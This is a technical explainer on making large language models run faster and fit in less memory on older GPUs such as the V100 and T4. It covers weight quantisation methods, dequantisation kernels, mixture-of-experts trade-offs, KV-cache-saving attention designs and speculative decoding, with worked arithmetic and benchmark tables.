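A four-bit code can take 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To store a row of weights, the software chooses a scale, divides each weight by it and rounds to the nearest code:

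scale = largest absolute weight ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

code = round(weight ÷ scale)

restored weight = scale × code

For example, a row might have the weights −0.80, 0.33, 0.14 and −0.06. At four bits the scale is 0.80 ÷ 8, or 0.10, and the codes are −8, 3, 1 and −1. The restored weights are −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10, so no weight has moved by more than half the scale.

The error in the layer's output, called the reconstruction error, matters more than the errors in single weights. If the four inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 10, the original row gives −0.93 and the restored row gives −1.40. The last weight causes 0.40 of the 0.47 difference. It is the smallest weight in the row but has by far the largest input.

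A single scale suits a row badly if one weight is much larger than the others. With a weight of −3.20 in the row, the scale would rise to 0.40, and both 0.14 and −0.06 would become zero. Most formats therefore divide each row into groups, often of 128 weights, and give each group its own 16-bit scale. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, count the cost as follows:

bits per weight = bits per code + 16 ÷ group size

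Four-bit codes in groups of 128 thus cost 4.125 bits per weight. Groups of 32 would follow the weights more closely but cost 4.5.

Quantised model files are often larger than their labels suggest, because publishers keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Sukthanker and Cameron found that the "2-bit" versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from Unsloth, a popular publisher of quantised models, take up between 2.42 and 3.12 bits per parameter. File size in bytes is a better guide than the label to what will fit on a card.

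### A 27-billion-parameter model on a V100

The table shows this calculation for a dense model with 27 billion parameters on a 32 GB V100, assuming groups of 128 weights and the same precision for every weight.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights (GB) | Memory left on the card (GB) | Decode ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.0 | Does not fit | None |
| 8.125 | 27.4 | 4.6 | 33 |
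| 4.125 | 13.9 | 18.1 | 65 |
| 3.125 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 85 |
| 2.125 | 7.2 | 24.8 | 125 |

The model needs two such cards at 16 bits but fits on one at four bits, leaving 18 GB for the KV cache and working space. The single card can then produce at most about 65 tokens per second for one user. An eight-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up more memory (16 GB) and has a lower maximum speed (56 tokens per second). In principle, quantisation therefore lets a V100 owner replace a small model with one that has more than three times as many parameters, without losing speed.

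### GPTQ: correcting for each error

Simple rounding treats each weight independently. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that, after rounding each weight, adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error.

GPTQ first runs a small sample of text through the model and records the inputs X that reach each layer. For a layer with weights W, it looks for quantised weights Ŵ that keep the squared difference between WX and ŴX as small as possible. It then computes the matrix H = 2XXᵀ, which records how strongly the layer's inputs rise and fall together, and inverts it. Working through the columns of W from left to right, it rounds column q and adjusts every column j that it has not yet rounded:

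new w_j = w_j − (w_q − rounded w_q) × [H⁻¹]_qj ÷ [H⁻¹]_qq

Suppose the second and third weights in the example, 0.33 and 0.14, always receive the same input, so only their sum of 0.47 matters. Rounding 0.33 to 0.30 loses 0.03. GPTQ adds this to the third weight, which becomes 0.17 and rounds to 0.20. The new sum is 0.50, which is closer to 0.47 than the 0.40 that simple rounding gives.

An earlier method chose the best order in which to quantise the weights separately for each row, which was far too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works nearly as well and lets all rows share the same inverse matrix, H⁻¹. They also process columns in blocks of 128 to reduce memory traffic. They precompute the parts of H⁻¹ they need with a Cholesky decomposition, a numerically stable technique that prevents small errors from building up, which can ruin whole layers. With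 these changes, GPTQ quantised a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on a single A100.

### AWQ: protecting the weights that matter

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observed in *AWQ* that a few weights matter much more than the rest. They quantised OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, to three bits and measured its perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Simple rounding raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the weight channels (the sets of weights that each multiply one input) at 16 bits. Choosing the channels with the largest inputs lowered perplexity to 11.39, while choosing those with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.37.

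Kernels run slowly when one matrix mixes 16-bit and three-bit weights, so AWQ protects the important channels by scaling them instead. Before rounding, it multiplies their weights by a factor s and divides their inputs by the same factor, which leaves the result unchanged apart from rounding error. In the example row, doubling the last weight gives −0.12, which rounds to −0.10. The input falls from 10 to 5, so the weight contributes −0.50 instead of the correct −0.60, and the error drops from 0.40 to 0.10.

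On average, the error of a protected channel falls by a factor of s as long as the group's scale stays the same. If s is too large, the enlarged weights raise the scale and the other weights in the group lose precision. For OPT-6.7B, perplexity was 11.92 with s = 2 but 12.36 with s = 4. AWQ therefore sets each channel's s to the average size of its inputs, raised to a power α. It tries values of α between 0 and 1 and keeps the one with the smallest reconstruction error.

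AWQ may cause overflow on cards that can only compute in FP16. In *LoopQ*, a benchmark of quantised robot-control models, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) report that an AWQ model crashed because an input exceeded the largest number FP16 can represent. They believe AWQ had enlarged that input by dividing it by a factor below one. BF16 has enough range to avoid this, but the tensor cores of the V100 and T4 don't support it.

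### Below four bits

Removing bits soon becomes expensive. Lee and Song (2025), in *Q-Palette*, give the theoretical minimum for weights that follow a normal distribution:

relative squared error ≥ 2^(−2 × bits)

The minimum is 0.4% at four bits, 1.6% at three and 6.3% at two. Sukthanker and Cameron calculate that an evenly spaced grid of codes gives 3.8% at three bits and 14.6% at two, more than twice the minimum in both cases.

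Several techniques narrow this gap. A rotation multiplies the weight matrix by another matrix that spreads each outlier over many weights, so that their distribution becomes nearly normal. The runtime then has to apply a matching rotation to the inputs. Vector quantisation stores one code for several weights. For example, if a table lists eight possible pairs of weights, each pair needs a three-bit code, or 1.5 bits per weight. Trellis-coded quantisation packs the weights into a long string of bits and decodes each weight from a window that overlaps with its neighbours' windows. Lee and Song's trellis codes come close to the theoretical minimum.

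More elaborate codes take the card more work to decode. On an RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, Lee and Song's kernels ran Llama 3.1 8B up to 2.61 times as fast at four bits as at 16, and up to 3.70 times as fast at two bits. These gains were smaller than the fourfold and eightfold reductions in the size of the weights. QTIP, an earlier trellis method, reached 2.91 times the 16-bit speed at two bits for a single request, but only 0.74 times with a batch of eight.

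Another approach gives more bits to the layers that need them most. Sukthanker and Cameron estimate how much rounding each layer would degrade the model, then divide a fixed total number of bits among the layers. Because two-bit grids are inefficient, the best division hardly uses them. For Qwen3-1.7B with an average of 2.0 bits, 75.3% of the weights are limited to the values −1, 0 and 1, and 18.7% get three bits. Giving every layer two bits lowered the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 43.0% to 28.4%.

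At around two bits per weight, even half a bit can matter. *Any-Rate* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B solved 3.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, at two bits and 24.6% at 2.5 bits. With rival methods, it solved between 35% and 41% at three bits.

### Training at low precision

GPTQ and AWQ quantise a model after training. Quantisation-aware training continues training the model with rounded weights so that it can adapt to the rounding errors. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training software has to approximate one, usually by treating the rounding step as if it changed nothing.

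Sukthanker and Cameron do this in two steps. They first freeze the codes and train mainly the scales, so that the quantised model's predictions match the original's, then let the codes change as well in a short second stage. Their version of Qwen3-14B takes up 3.74 GB and scores 94.8% on MATH-500, compared with 97.5% for the original at 29.5 GB. It would fit on every card covered here, and a V100 could generate at most about 240 tokens per second with it. MATH-500 is a favourable test, because they used similar mathematics problems to choose the final version. Their format also suits old hardware, because restoring a weight takes a single multiplication and no table or rotation.

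The choice of training text also matters. A quantised model that reasons at length builds on its own earlier output, including its errors, but fixed training examples do not contain those errors. *Right On Q* (2026) describes a method that trains the model on its own answers. Qwen3-4B, quantised to two bits with this method, had a higher average score across nine benchmarks than any rival two-bit version of Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size. This training needs far more computing power than GPTQ, but one group can do it and publish the quantised model for everyone with an older card.

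### Why a smaller model can run slower

Most quantised models combine four-bit weights with 16-bit inputs, so the card has to convert the weights before its tensor cores can multiply them. *LMDeploy Accelerates Mixed-Precision LLM Inference with TurboMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The kernel loads the packed weights and their scales into on-chip memory, moves them into registers (the small, very fast storage next to the arithmetic units), converts them to FP16 and passes them to the tensor cores. Ordinary conversion instructions are slow and can become the bottleneck.

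Performance is worse still if a separate kernel converts the weights and writes the expanded values to main memory. For each weight, the card then reads half a byte, writes two bytes and reads those two bytes back. That is 4.5 bytes of traffic, compared with two for an unquantised model. The quantised model takes up less permanent storage but decodes more slowly than the original.

Licardo and Tanković (2025), in *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce*, quantised a version of Llama 3.2 1B to four bits with GPTQ and tested it on a T4. Memory use fell by 41%, from 3.27 to 1.93 GB, but speed fell by 82%, from 44.56 to 7.92 tokens per second, and each token took almost six times as much energy.

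They infer that the T4 had to convert the weights back to a higher precision, and expect the result to reverse on newer cards with native low-precision arithmetic. Conversion is a plausible cause, but the lack of native support isn't, because the T4's tensor cores support four-bit integers and the fastest four-bit kernels on newer cards also convert the weights to 16 bits. An expanded copy in main memory can't explain the whole slowdown either, since it would increase traffic by a factor of 2.25 and the model became 5.6 times slower. The most likely cause is an inefficient kernel.

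### Marlin, and the cards that can run it

Marlin, a kernel for Ampere cards, avoids the problem by converting each weight in the registers and using it immediately, without writing the expanded value to memory. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) explains how Marlin avoids slow conversion instructions. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring FP16 numbers are exactly 1 apart. The kernel can therefore insert a four-bit code q into the lowest bits of the pattern for 1,024 to get the FP16 number 1,024 + q, then subtract 1,024 to get q.

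Marlin also loads the next weights while it converts and multiplies the current ones, so the conversion adds almost no time. According to *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025), Marlin's developers measured close to the ideal fourfold speed-up over 16-bit for matrix multiplication alone, at batch sizes up to 16 to 32. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), Lian, Krichene and colleagues measured the speed of generation as a whole with Marlin in vLLM, and found it was 1.2 to 1.4 times the 16-bit speed at batch sizes from 1 to 16.

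An older version of vLLM's *Supported Hardware* lists Marlin only for Ampere and later cards. In December 2025, vLLM contributor jinzhen-lin (2025) proposed a version for Turing. Turing can't copy data into on-chip memory in the background, so this version uses ordinary copies. It also replaces each of Ampere's m16n8k16 instructions with two of Turing's m16n8k8 instructions. It adds up the products in 16 bits, which is twice as fast on Turing as 32 bits but carries a small risk of overflow.

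jinzhen-lin tested it on an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card of the T4's generation. With a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the kernel was 3.0 times as fast as PyTorch's 16-bit multiplication for one token and 3.2 times as fast for 16. For 256 tokens it was only 1.15 times as fast, because arithmetic had become the limit. Four-bit weights can therefore be much faster than 16-bit weights on Turing, which supports the view that software caused the slowdown on Licardo and Tanković's T4.

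Volta has no official version of Marlin. The same vLLM table lists a basic GPTQ kernel for Volta but none for AWQ. The V100 fork by 1CatAI adapts kernels from TurboMind. Before inference, TurboMind temporarily widens the weights to 16 bits, passes them through the card's normal loading instructions, and packs them in the resulting order. Developers can therefore port it to another GPU generation without designing a new layout by hand. Zhang and colleagues tested TurboMind only on Ampere and later cards, where its latency was on average 30% lower than that of other frameworks.

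*APT-LLM* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids converting weights to 16 bits. It splits both weights and inputs into matrices of single bits, multiplies these with the tensor cores' one-bit instructions, shifts each result to its proper place value and adds the results up. Two-bit weights and two-bit inputs need four such products. On an RTX 3090, this was up to 3.99 times as fast as 16-bit inference. The method also reduces arithmetic, so it can speed up prefill. However, it requires low-precision inputs as well as weights, which reduces accuracy, and the V100 lacks the one-bit instructions it uses.

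### Long prompts and busy servers

Weight quantisation reduces memory traffic, so it does little for work limited by arithmetic. LoopQ illustrates this with robot-control models, which mostly process a prompt of several hundred tokens in one pass and generate little text. One of them, π0.5, processes 968 tokens at once, and its main language layers perform about 498 operations per byte. That is well above the point where arithmetic becomes the limit on the H100 that Bukhari and colleagues used.

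The test used the same four-bit files on three cards with two kinds of kernel. One kind converts the weights to FP16, while the other rounds the inputs to eight bits and multiplies integers. The table gives the time per call relative to the 16-bit model in the same software.

| Card | Conversion to FP16 | Eight-bit integer kernels |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (π0.5 only) | 11–24% longer | 24–33% longer |
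| L4 | 11–25% longer | 4–14% shorter |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 13–42% longer | Up to 93% longer |

Peak memory fell to between a half and a third on all three cards, but only one combination, on the L4, was faster. Bukhari and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation: the L4 has little bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, so saving bytes helps it more. Their fused kernel took 6.8 times as long as the 16-bit model on the H100, so fusion does not guarantee speed. These results have little bearing on chatbots, which spend most of their time in decode. However, they suggest that quantisation may slow the summarising of long documents on a V100, which has a crossover of only 139 operations per byte and no fast integer arithmetic in its tensor cores.

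In *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization*, Shi and Ding (2025) compared an Ampere A100 with an H100 under steady streams of requests. They ran Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, at 16 bits and in several quantised versions. On the 40 GB A100, four-bit weights raised the memory available for the KV cache from about 12 GB to 30 GB. The H100, with twice the memory, had about 53 GB available for the cache even at 16 bits.

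Quantisation did not close the speed gap between the A100 and the H100. The A100 had higher latency, and its quantised models sustained a lower maximum request rate within a latency target than the 16-bit model on the H100. A busy server needs computing power as well as memory. At low to moderate load, however, quantisation saved on average 9.6% to 35.6% more energy on the A100, with 16-bit inference on the H100 as the baseline. Shi and Ding attribute this to the H100's higher power limit of 700 watts, compared with 400 for the A100.

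### Eight-bit and four-bit floating-point formats

Developers increasingly publish models in FP8 or FP4, which newer tensor cores support natively. The values these formats can represent are close together near zero and further apart at larger magnitudes. NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit format, stores an eight-bit scale for every 16 weights, so it uses 4.5 bits per weight. MXFP4, an industry standard, stores one scale for every 32 weights and uses 4.25 bits per weight.

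Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* explains that Turing and Ampere cards can't do arithmetic in FP8 but can run models with FP8 weights through Marlin. As with four-bit integers, this speeds up decode but not prefill. The Turing version of Marlin by jinzhen-lin also accepts NVFP4, but not MXFP4, because Marlin requires BF16 inputs for that format. It therefore can't run the original files of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Owners can often find the same model in an integer format, but converting a model that is already four-bit adds a second round of errors.

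### Quantising the KV cache

Once the weights are small, the key-value cache becomes a large part of what the card reads. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 4.1 GB at four bits, and a 16-bit cache for 32,000 tokens takes up another 4.2 GB. A V100 could then produce at most 108 tokens per second. Storing the cache in eight bits would raise that limit to about 145 and double the number of tokens that fit in the remaining memory.

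In Shi and Ding's tests on the H100, however, compressing the cache raised latency for every method and sometimes cancelled nearly all the speed gained from weight-only quantisation. Most of their requests were under 1,000 tokens, so the cache was small and compressing it saved little memory traffic. Zhang and colleagues point to another cause, which is that the kernel must fetch and convert the keys before attention can start, leaving the tensor cores idle. They reduce this delay in TurboMind by loading the next part of the cache during the current calculation. On an old card without such a kernel, a quantised cache is mainly useful for fitting longer conversations or more users into memory.

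### Accuracy at four, three and two bits

Lian and colleagues tested recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives two Qwen3 models' average scores, in per cent, on six reasoning benchmarks and three general ones. The second model is a mixture of experts.

| Model and method | Reasoning: 16 / 4 / 3 bits | General: 16 / 4 / 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
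| Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | 72.5 / 71.6 / 67.1 | 63.7 / 60.7 / 61.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AWQ | 72.5 / 73.2 / 45.7 | 63.7 / 63.3 / 60.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPTQ | 74.8 / 74.6 / 74.7 | 73.0 / 73.0 / 71.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, AWQ | 74.8 / 74.1 / 68.4 | 73.0 / 71.7 / 68.7 |

At four bits, models quantised with GPTQ or AWQ lose little or no accuracy on reasoning. Differences of a point or two mean little, because each benchmark had at most 100 questions. At three bits, Qwen3-4B loses much more accuracy than Qwen3-30B, and the choice of method matters a great deal. On AIME25, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, Qwen3-4B fell from 76.7% to 63.3% with GPTQ and to 20.0% with AWQ. Simple rounding worked poorly for Qwen3-4B even at four bits, with a reasoning average of 61.2%, but did not harm Qwen3-30B.

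*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a seven-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 63.5% over five benchmarks at 16 bits, 65.2% with four-bit GPTQ and 56.0% with three-bit GPTQ. Small models can also lose accuracy at four bits, depending on the format. Licardo and Tanković trained a one-billion-parameter model to interpret shopping requests. It kept its 99% accuracy with four-bit GPTQ, but in llama.cpp's file format it scored 99% at five bits, 89% at four and 60% at three.

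Damage from quantisation may not show up on easy tests. When Sukthanker and Cameron left out parts of their two-bit method, the average over seven standard question-answering tasks stayed between 53.7% and 54.8%, while the score on MATH-500 dropped by 6 to 15 points. A long solution can fail at any of thousands of steps, whereas a multiple-choice question requires one good prediction. Lian and colleagues tested models on short prompts that led to long answers, about 21,000 tokens per AIME25 problem for Qwen3-4B, so their results are evidence about long reasoning but don't show how well a quantised model finds information in a long document.

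Quantisation can also make a model's answers longer. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B generated 12% more reasoning tokens when quantised to four bits with GPTQ, and 49% more at three bits. With three-bit AWQ it generated almost four times as many. Much of the extra text repeated or rechecked earlier steps. If a four-bit model generates tokens 1.3 times as fast but needs 12% more of them, it finishes only 1.16 times as fast. In one of their tests, Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds at four bits and 285 at 16, so quantisation saved no time.

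## Architecture and decoding methods that read less memory per token

Quantisation makes each weight smaller, but a dense model still reads every weight for every token. Designers can build a model that needs only a fraction of its weights for each token, or one whose attention stores less about earlier tokens. Speculative decoding leaves the model unchanged and can produce several tokens each time the model reads its weights.

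### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's weights. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router. The router scores all the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores:

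output = sum over the chosen experts of (router weight × expert's output)

Some models add a shared expert that processes every token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts per MoE layer and Kimi-K2 has 384, according to *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026), and both use eight per token.

The total parameters of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (Opus and Lu, 2026) describes the model as having 40 layers, each with one shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which eight are active.

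With four-bit codes in groups of 128, the MoE model takes up about 18 GB, but the card reads only about 1.5 GB per token. A V100 can then decode at most about 580 tokens per second, compared with 65 for a dense 27-billion-parameter model. The MoE also needs only about 6 billion operations per token, compared with 54 billion for the dense model, which helps it process long prompts faster.

Each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts, or one thirty-second of their weights. Since the model has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active per token, the routed experts must hold about 33 billion and the parts that every token uses about 2 billion. Only about 1 billion of the 3 billion active parameters are therefore in routed experts.

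### Why the real speed is much lower

At 580 tokens per second, a V100 would have 1.7 milliseconds per token, or 43 microseconds for each of the 40 layers. Each layer would need a dozen or more kernels, and starting a kernel can take several microseconds. Many of these kernels are too small to use the whole card, and the experts can't start until the router has chosen them.

Apple's M3 Ultra has a memory bandwidth of 819 GB/s, close to the V100's 900 GB/s. oMLX's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* lists 97 tokens per second for the previous version of the model, serving a single user on that chip. Peak memory was about 20 GB, which implies roughly four bits per weight. At that precision, the speed was less than a fifth of the bandwidth ceiling. A V100 may be faster or slower, depending on its kernels.

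*Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a small MoE with dense models. The tests used four-bit versions in llama.cpp on an Apple M2 Pro laptop and a Jetson Orin Nano, an 8 GB NVIDIA board with an Ampere GPU.

| Model | Active / total parameters (billions) | M2 Pro (tokens per second) | Jetson (tokens per second) | Peak memory on Jetson (GiB) |
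|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 / 1.0 | 127.4 | 33.4 | 1.87 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.3 / 6.9 | 114.5 | 22.9 | 8.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 / 1.5 | 88.0 | 24.6 | 2.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 / 2.0 | 59.9 | 15.4 | 3.44 |

They conclude that inference cost follows total parameters on bandwidth-limited hardware. The memory figures fit that conclusion, but the speeds do not. OLMoE's file is five times as large as Llama's, yet OLMoE was only 10% slower on the laptop and 31% slower on the Jetson. It was also faster than Gemma on both devices, despite having more than three times as many total parameters. On the Jetson, OLMoE filled the memory and relied on swap space, which may explain part of the larger gap. Routing was not the main problem there, since it took less than 9% of the computing time in the MoE layers.

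### Batching and long prompts

Batching helps a dense model because all requests use the same weights. In an MoE, different requests usually need different experts. If B tokens chose their experts independently and all experts were equally popular, one step would read this share of them:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 8 ÷ 256)^B

The table applies this to the 35-billion-parameter MoE and compares it with the dense 27-billion-parameter model, both at four bits on a V100. It leaves out the KV cache.

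| Requests | Share of experts read | MoE: GB read per step | MoE ceiling (total tokens per second) | Dense ceiling (total tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5 | 580 | 65 |
| 4 | 12% | 3.0 | 1,180 | 260 |
| 16 | 40% | 7.8 | 1,850 | 1,030 |
| 32 | 64% | 11.9 | 2,420 | 2,070 |
| 64 | 87% | 15.8 | 3,640 | 2,310 |

The MoE's ninefold lead shrinks to 1.2-fold at 32 requests. It grows again at 64 because the V100's arithmetic speed by then limits the dense model, while the MoE needs far fewer operations per token. In practice, the router picks some experts more often than others, so a batch reads somewhat fewer experts than the formula predicts.

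oMLX measured 172 tokens per second in total for two requests and 281 for four, 2.9 times the speed of one. The bytes read would allow only a factor of two, but batching also spreads the fixed delays over more tokens. An MoE that runs far below its ceiling can therefore gain more from a small batch than the table suggests.

A long prompt activates nearly all the experts, so prefill reads almost the whole model. This matters little if each expert receives many tokens. But when Opus and Lu processed a 947-token prompt with a version that had 128 experts per layer, each expert received only about 59 tokens, and the matrix products ran well below the card's peak speed.

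### The capacity problem

An MoE model needs less bandwidth and arithmetic per token, but it doesn't need less memory capacity. The router chooses experts separately for each token and layer, so all the experts have to be in memory. The four-bit version of the 35-billion-parameter model fits on a 24 GB P40 or RTX 3090 and on a 32 GB V100. It doesn't fit on a T4 or a 16 GB V100, but the four-bit dense 27-billion-parameter model barely fits on both. Owners of those cards might have to use the dense model, even though its weights take much longer to read for each token.

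Storing each weight in fewer bits is one way around this. *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti* describes a roughly three-bit version of the model that runs with its full context of 262,144 tokens on a recent gaming card with 16 GB of memory, as much as a T4.

Another option is to delete experts. Opus and Lu used REAP, which ranks experts by how strongly the router favours them and how large their outputs are, to remove the lowest-ranked half in each layer. This shrank the four-bit model to about 10.5 GB but didn't change decode speed, because each token still used eight experts. REAP's developers report almost no loss on generative tasks after removing half the experts, but Opus and Lu checked their model on only one small exam-grading task, which is thin evidence for a model that has lost almost half its weights.

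### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

The experts can also stay in the host computer's main memory, which is cheaper and easier to expand than a card's. The card then holds the parts that every token uses, the KV cache, and as many experts as still fit. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use the remaining experts. The runtime can copy them to the card when a token needs them, or the host's CPU can run them in place and send only the results to the card.

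For a single user, the second way is usually faster. The routed experts for one token of the 35-billion-parameter model take up about 0.53 GB at four bits. The V100's PCIe link moves about 16 GB/s in each direction (the datasheet's 32 GB/s counts both), so copying them all would take 33 milliseconds and limit decode to 30 tokens per second. A modern desktop CPU reads system memory at about 90 GB/s, so it would read the same experts in about 6 milliseconds.

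Some systems try to hide the copying time by predicting which experts the next layer will need and fetching them early. If the prediction is wrong or the copy takes too long, the card has to wait. If the experts run on the CPU instead, the card finishes its part quickly and then waits for the CPU. The scheduler in *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* therefore divides the experts between the CPU and the card anew for each decoding call, using estimates of how long each will take. Each decision takes 0.1 to 0.17 milliseconds. As a conversation gets longer, the KV cache grows and leaves less room for experts on the card.

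Copying experts to the GPU makes more sense in prefill, because hundreds or thousands of tokens share each transfer. Opus and Lu used the GPU only for prefill on a Tesla C2075, a pre-Pascal card from 2011 with 6 GB of memory. The card processed the prompt while the host streamed the experts to it layer by layer, and two Intel CPUs of similar age generated the answer. Prefill took 37.5 seconds for a 947-token prompt, and decode ran at 8.6 tokens per second.

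The card took no part in decode, so 8.6 tokens per second is the speed of an old CPU running a sparse model. Moving just the last step of each token, the choice among all the words in the vocabulary, to the idle card slowed decoding from 116 to 139 milliseconds per token. Using four experts per token instead of eight reduced the original 116 milliseconds only to 103. The routed experts accounted for about a quarter of the time, and the rest went mostly to weights that every token uses, which a card with more memory and newer kernels could handle.

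Adding an old card to a system with a fast CPU doesn't always speed up decoding much. Kang's *Running a 35B MoE (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B)* tested a four-bit version of the model on Pascal gaming cards with 11 GB each. One card with a recent Intel i9 processor generated 16.8 tokens per second, two generated about 20, and the processor alone generated 17.1. The cards' bandwidth would allow far higher speeds, so the limit was probably the software or how the work was divided.

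Much larger models run the same way. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) reports 28 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 at four bits and 21.5 at eight, on a two-processor machine with consumer GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, so generating 28 tokens per second at four bits requires reading more than 500 GB/s, most of it from main memory. The machine also needs well over 300 GB of main memory. *Qwen3.5-397B IQ4_NL Measured* reports an average of 22.5 tokens per second for a model with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, and the speed changed little as the context grew. A prompt of 15,866 tokens took 42.6 seconds to process, which would be a long wait in a chat.

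### How attention variants shrink the KV cache

With so few weights to read per token, the KV cache soon makes up a large share of the memory traffic. Its size is proportional to the number of layers, the number of key-value heads, the size of each head, the bytes per number and the number of tokens. Quantising the cache reduces the bytes per number, and changes to the architecture reduce the other factors. Developers have to make these changes before or during training, so the owner of a card can get them only by choosing a different model.

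Grouped-query attention reduces the number of key-value heads by having several query heads share one set of keys and values, instead of each having its own, as in the original design. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so each token takes 131,072 bytes of cache instead of 524,288.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer, and the model can derive the keys and values for all heads from it. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers instead of the 32,768 that 128 separate heads would need, a 57-fold reduction. At 16 bits, its 61 layers need about 70 kB per token, about half as much as the far smaller Llama.

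The speedup is smaller on a V100 than on an H100. All 128 heads work on the same compressed list, so attention performs about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads. The V100's crossover is 139 operations per byte, so arithmetic would limit this part of decode. Bandwidth would still limit it on the H100, whose crossover is 295. The saving in memory capacity is the same on both.

A sliding-window attention layer stores keys and values for only a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Google's Gemma 3 uses five such layers, each with a window of 1,024 tokens, for every layer with full attention. At 32,000 tokens of context, its key-value cache is about 19% of the size it would be with full attention in every layer. Information from earlier tokens can still affect the answer, but mainly through the full-attention layers.

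Linear attention removes the growing cache from a layer altogether. Each head keeps a matrix S of fixed size and updates it with every token. In the gated delta network, the version in Qwen3.6, the update is

S_new = α × S × (I − β × k × kᵀ) + β × v × kᵀ

k and v are the token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix. The factor α makes older content fade, and β controls how much the new value replaces what S already stored under a similar key. Because S has a fixed size, it can't preserve every detail of a long text, so hybrid models keep full attention in some layers.

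Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses gated delta networks in 30 of its 40 layers. Each of these layers stores a 128 × 128 matrix for each of its 32 heads, which takes about 63 MB in total at 32 bits, regardless of text length. The other ten layers use full attention and have two key-value heads of 256 numbers each, so at 16 bits the cache grows by 20,480 bytes per token. The table compares this model with a hypothetical version that uses full attention in all 40 layers, both with four-bit weights on a V100.

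| Context (tokens) | Hybrid: cache (GB) | Hybrid: ceiling (tokens per second) | Full attention: cache (GB) | Full attention: ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7 | 406 | 2.7 | 213 |
| 131,072 | 2.7 | 213 | 10.7 | 73 |
| 262,144 | 5.4 | 130 | 21.5 | Does not fit |

A single 32 GB V100 could therefore hold the model and its longest context. The Kaitchup newsletter notes that the model's smaller cache also lets it handle more simultaneous requests than older models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B can.

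A long context can slow such a model only slightly. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a benchmark on NVIDIA's developer forum, an eight-bit version ran on two DGX Sparks, small NVIDIA desktop machines. It generated 73 tokens per second with 32,768 tokens of context and 64 with 131,072, so quadrupling the context reduced speed by 12%.

However, inefficient software can reduce this advantage. In oMLX's test on the M3 Ultra, speed fell from 97 to 77 tokens per second as the context grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Each token took 2.6 milliseconds longer, but reading the larger cache should account for only about 0.4 milliseconds of that.

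Linear attention also makes it harder to reuse earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. A gated delta network keeps only its latest matrix, which already mixes in whatever came after the shared text. Opus and Lu saved copies of the matrices at intervals and restarted from the last copy that matched the new request. This cut the time to read a repeated prompt of 1,871 tokens from 78.4 seconds to 0.5.

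### Speculative decoding and multi-token prediction

In single-user decode, the card spends most of its time reading weights and has arithmetic to spare. Speculative decoding uses it to check several tokens at once:

1. A cheap method drafts the next k tokens, one after another or all together.
2. The main model processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass, as it would a short prompt, which gives its own prediction at each position.
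3. The runtime accepts drafted tokens from left to right until the first one that fails the check, and discards the rest.
4. It adds one token from the main model at that point, so every pass produces at least one.

If the main model always picks its most likely token, the runtime accepts a drafted token only when it matches that token. If the model samples, the runtime accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p ÷ q), where p is the main model's probability for the token and q is the draft's. After a rejection, it samples a replacement from the part of the main model's distribution that exceeds the draft's. This procedure preserves the main model's output distribution exactly, so bad drafts slow generation without reducing output quality.

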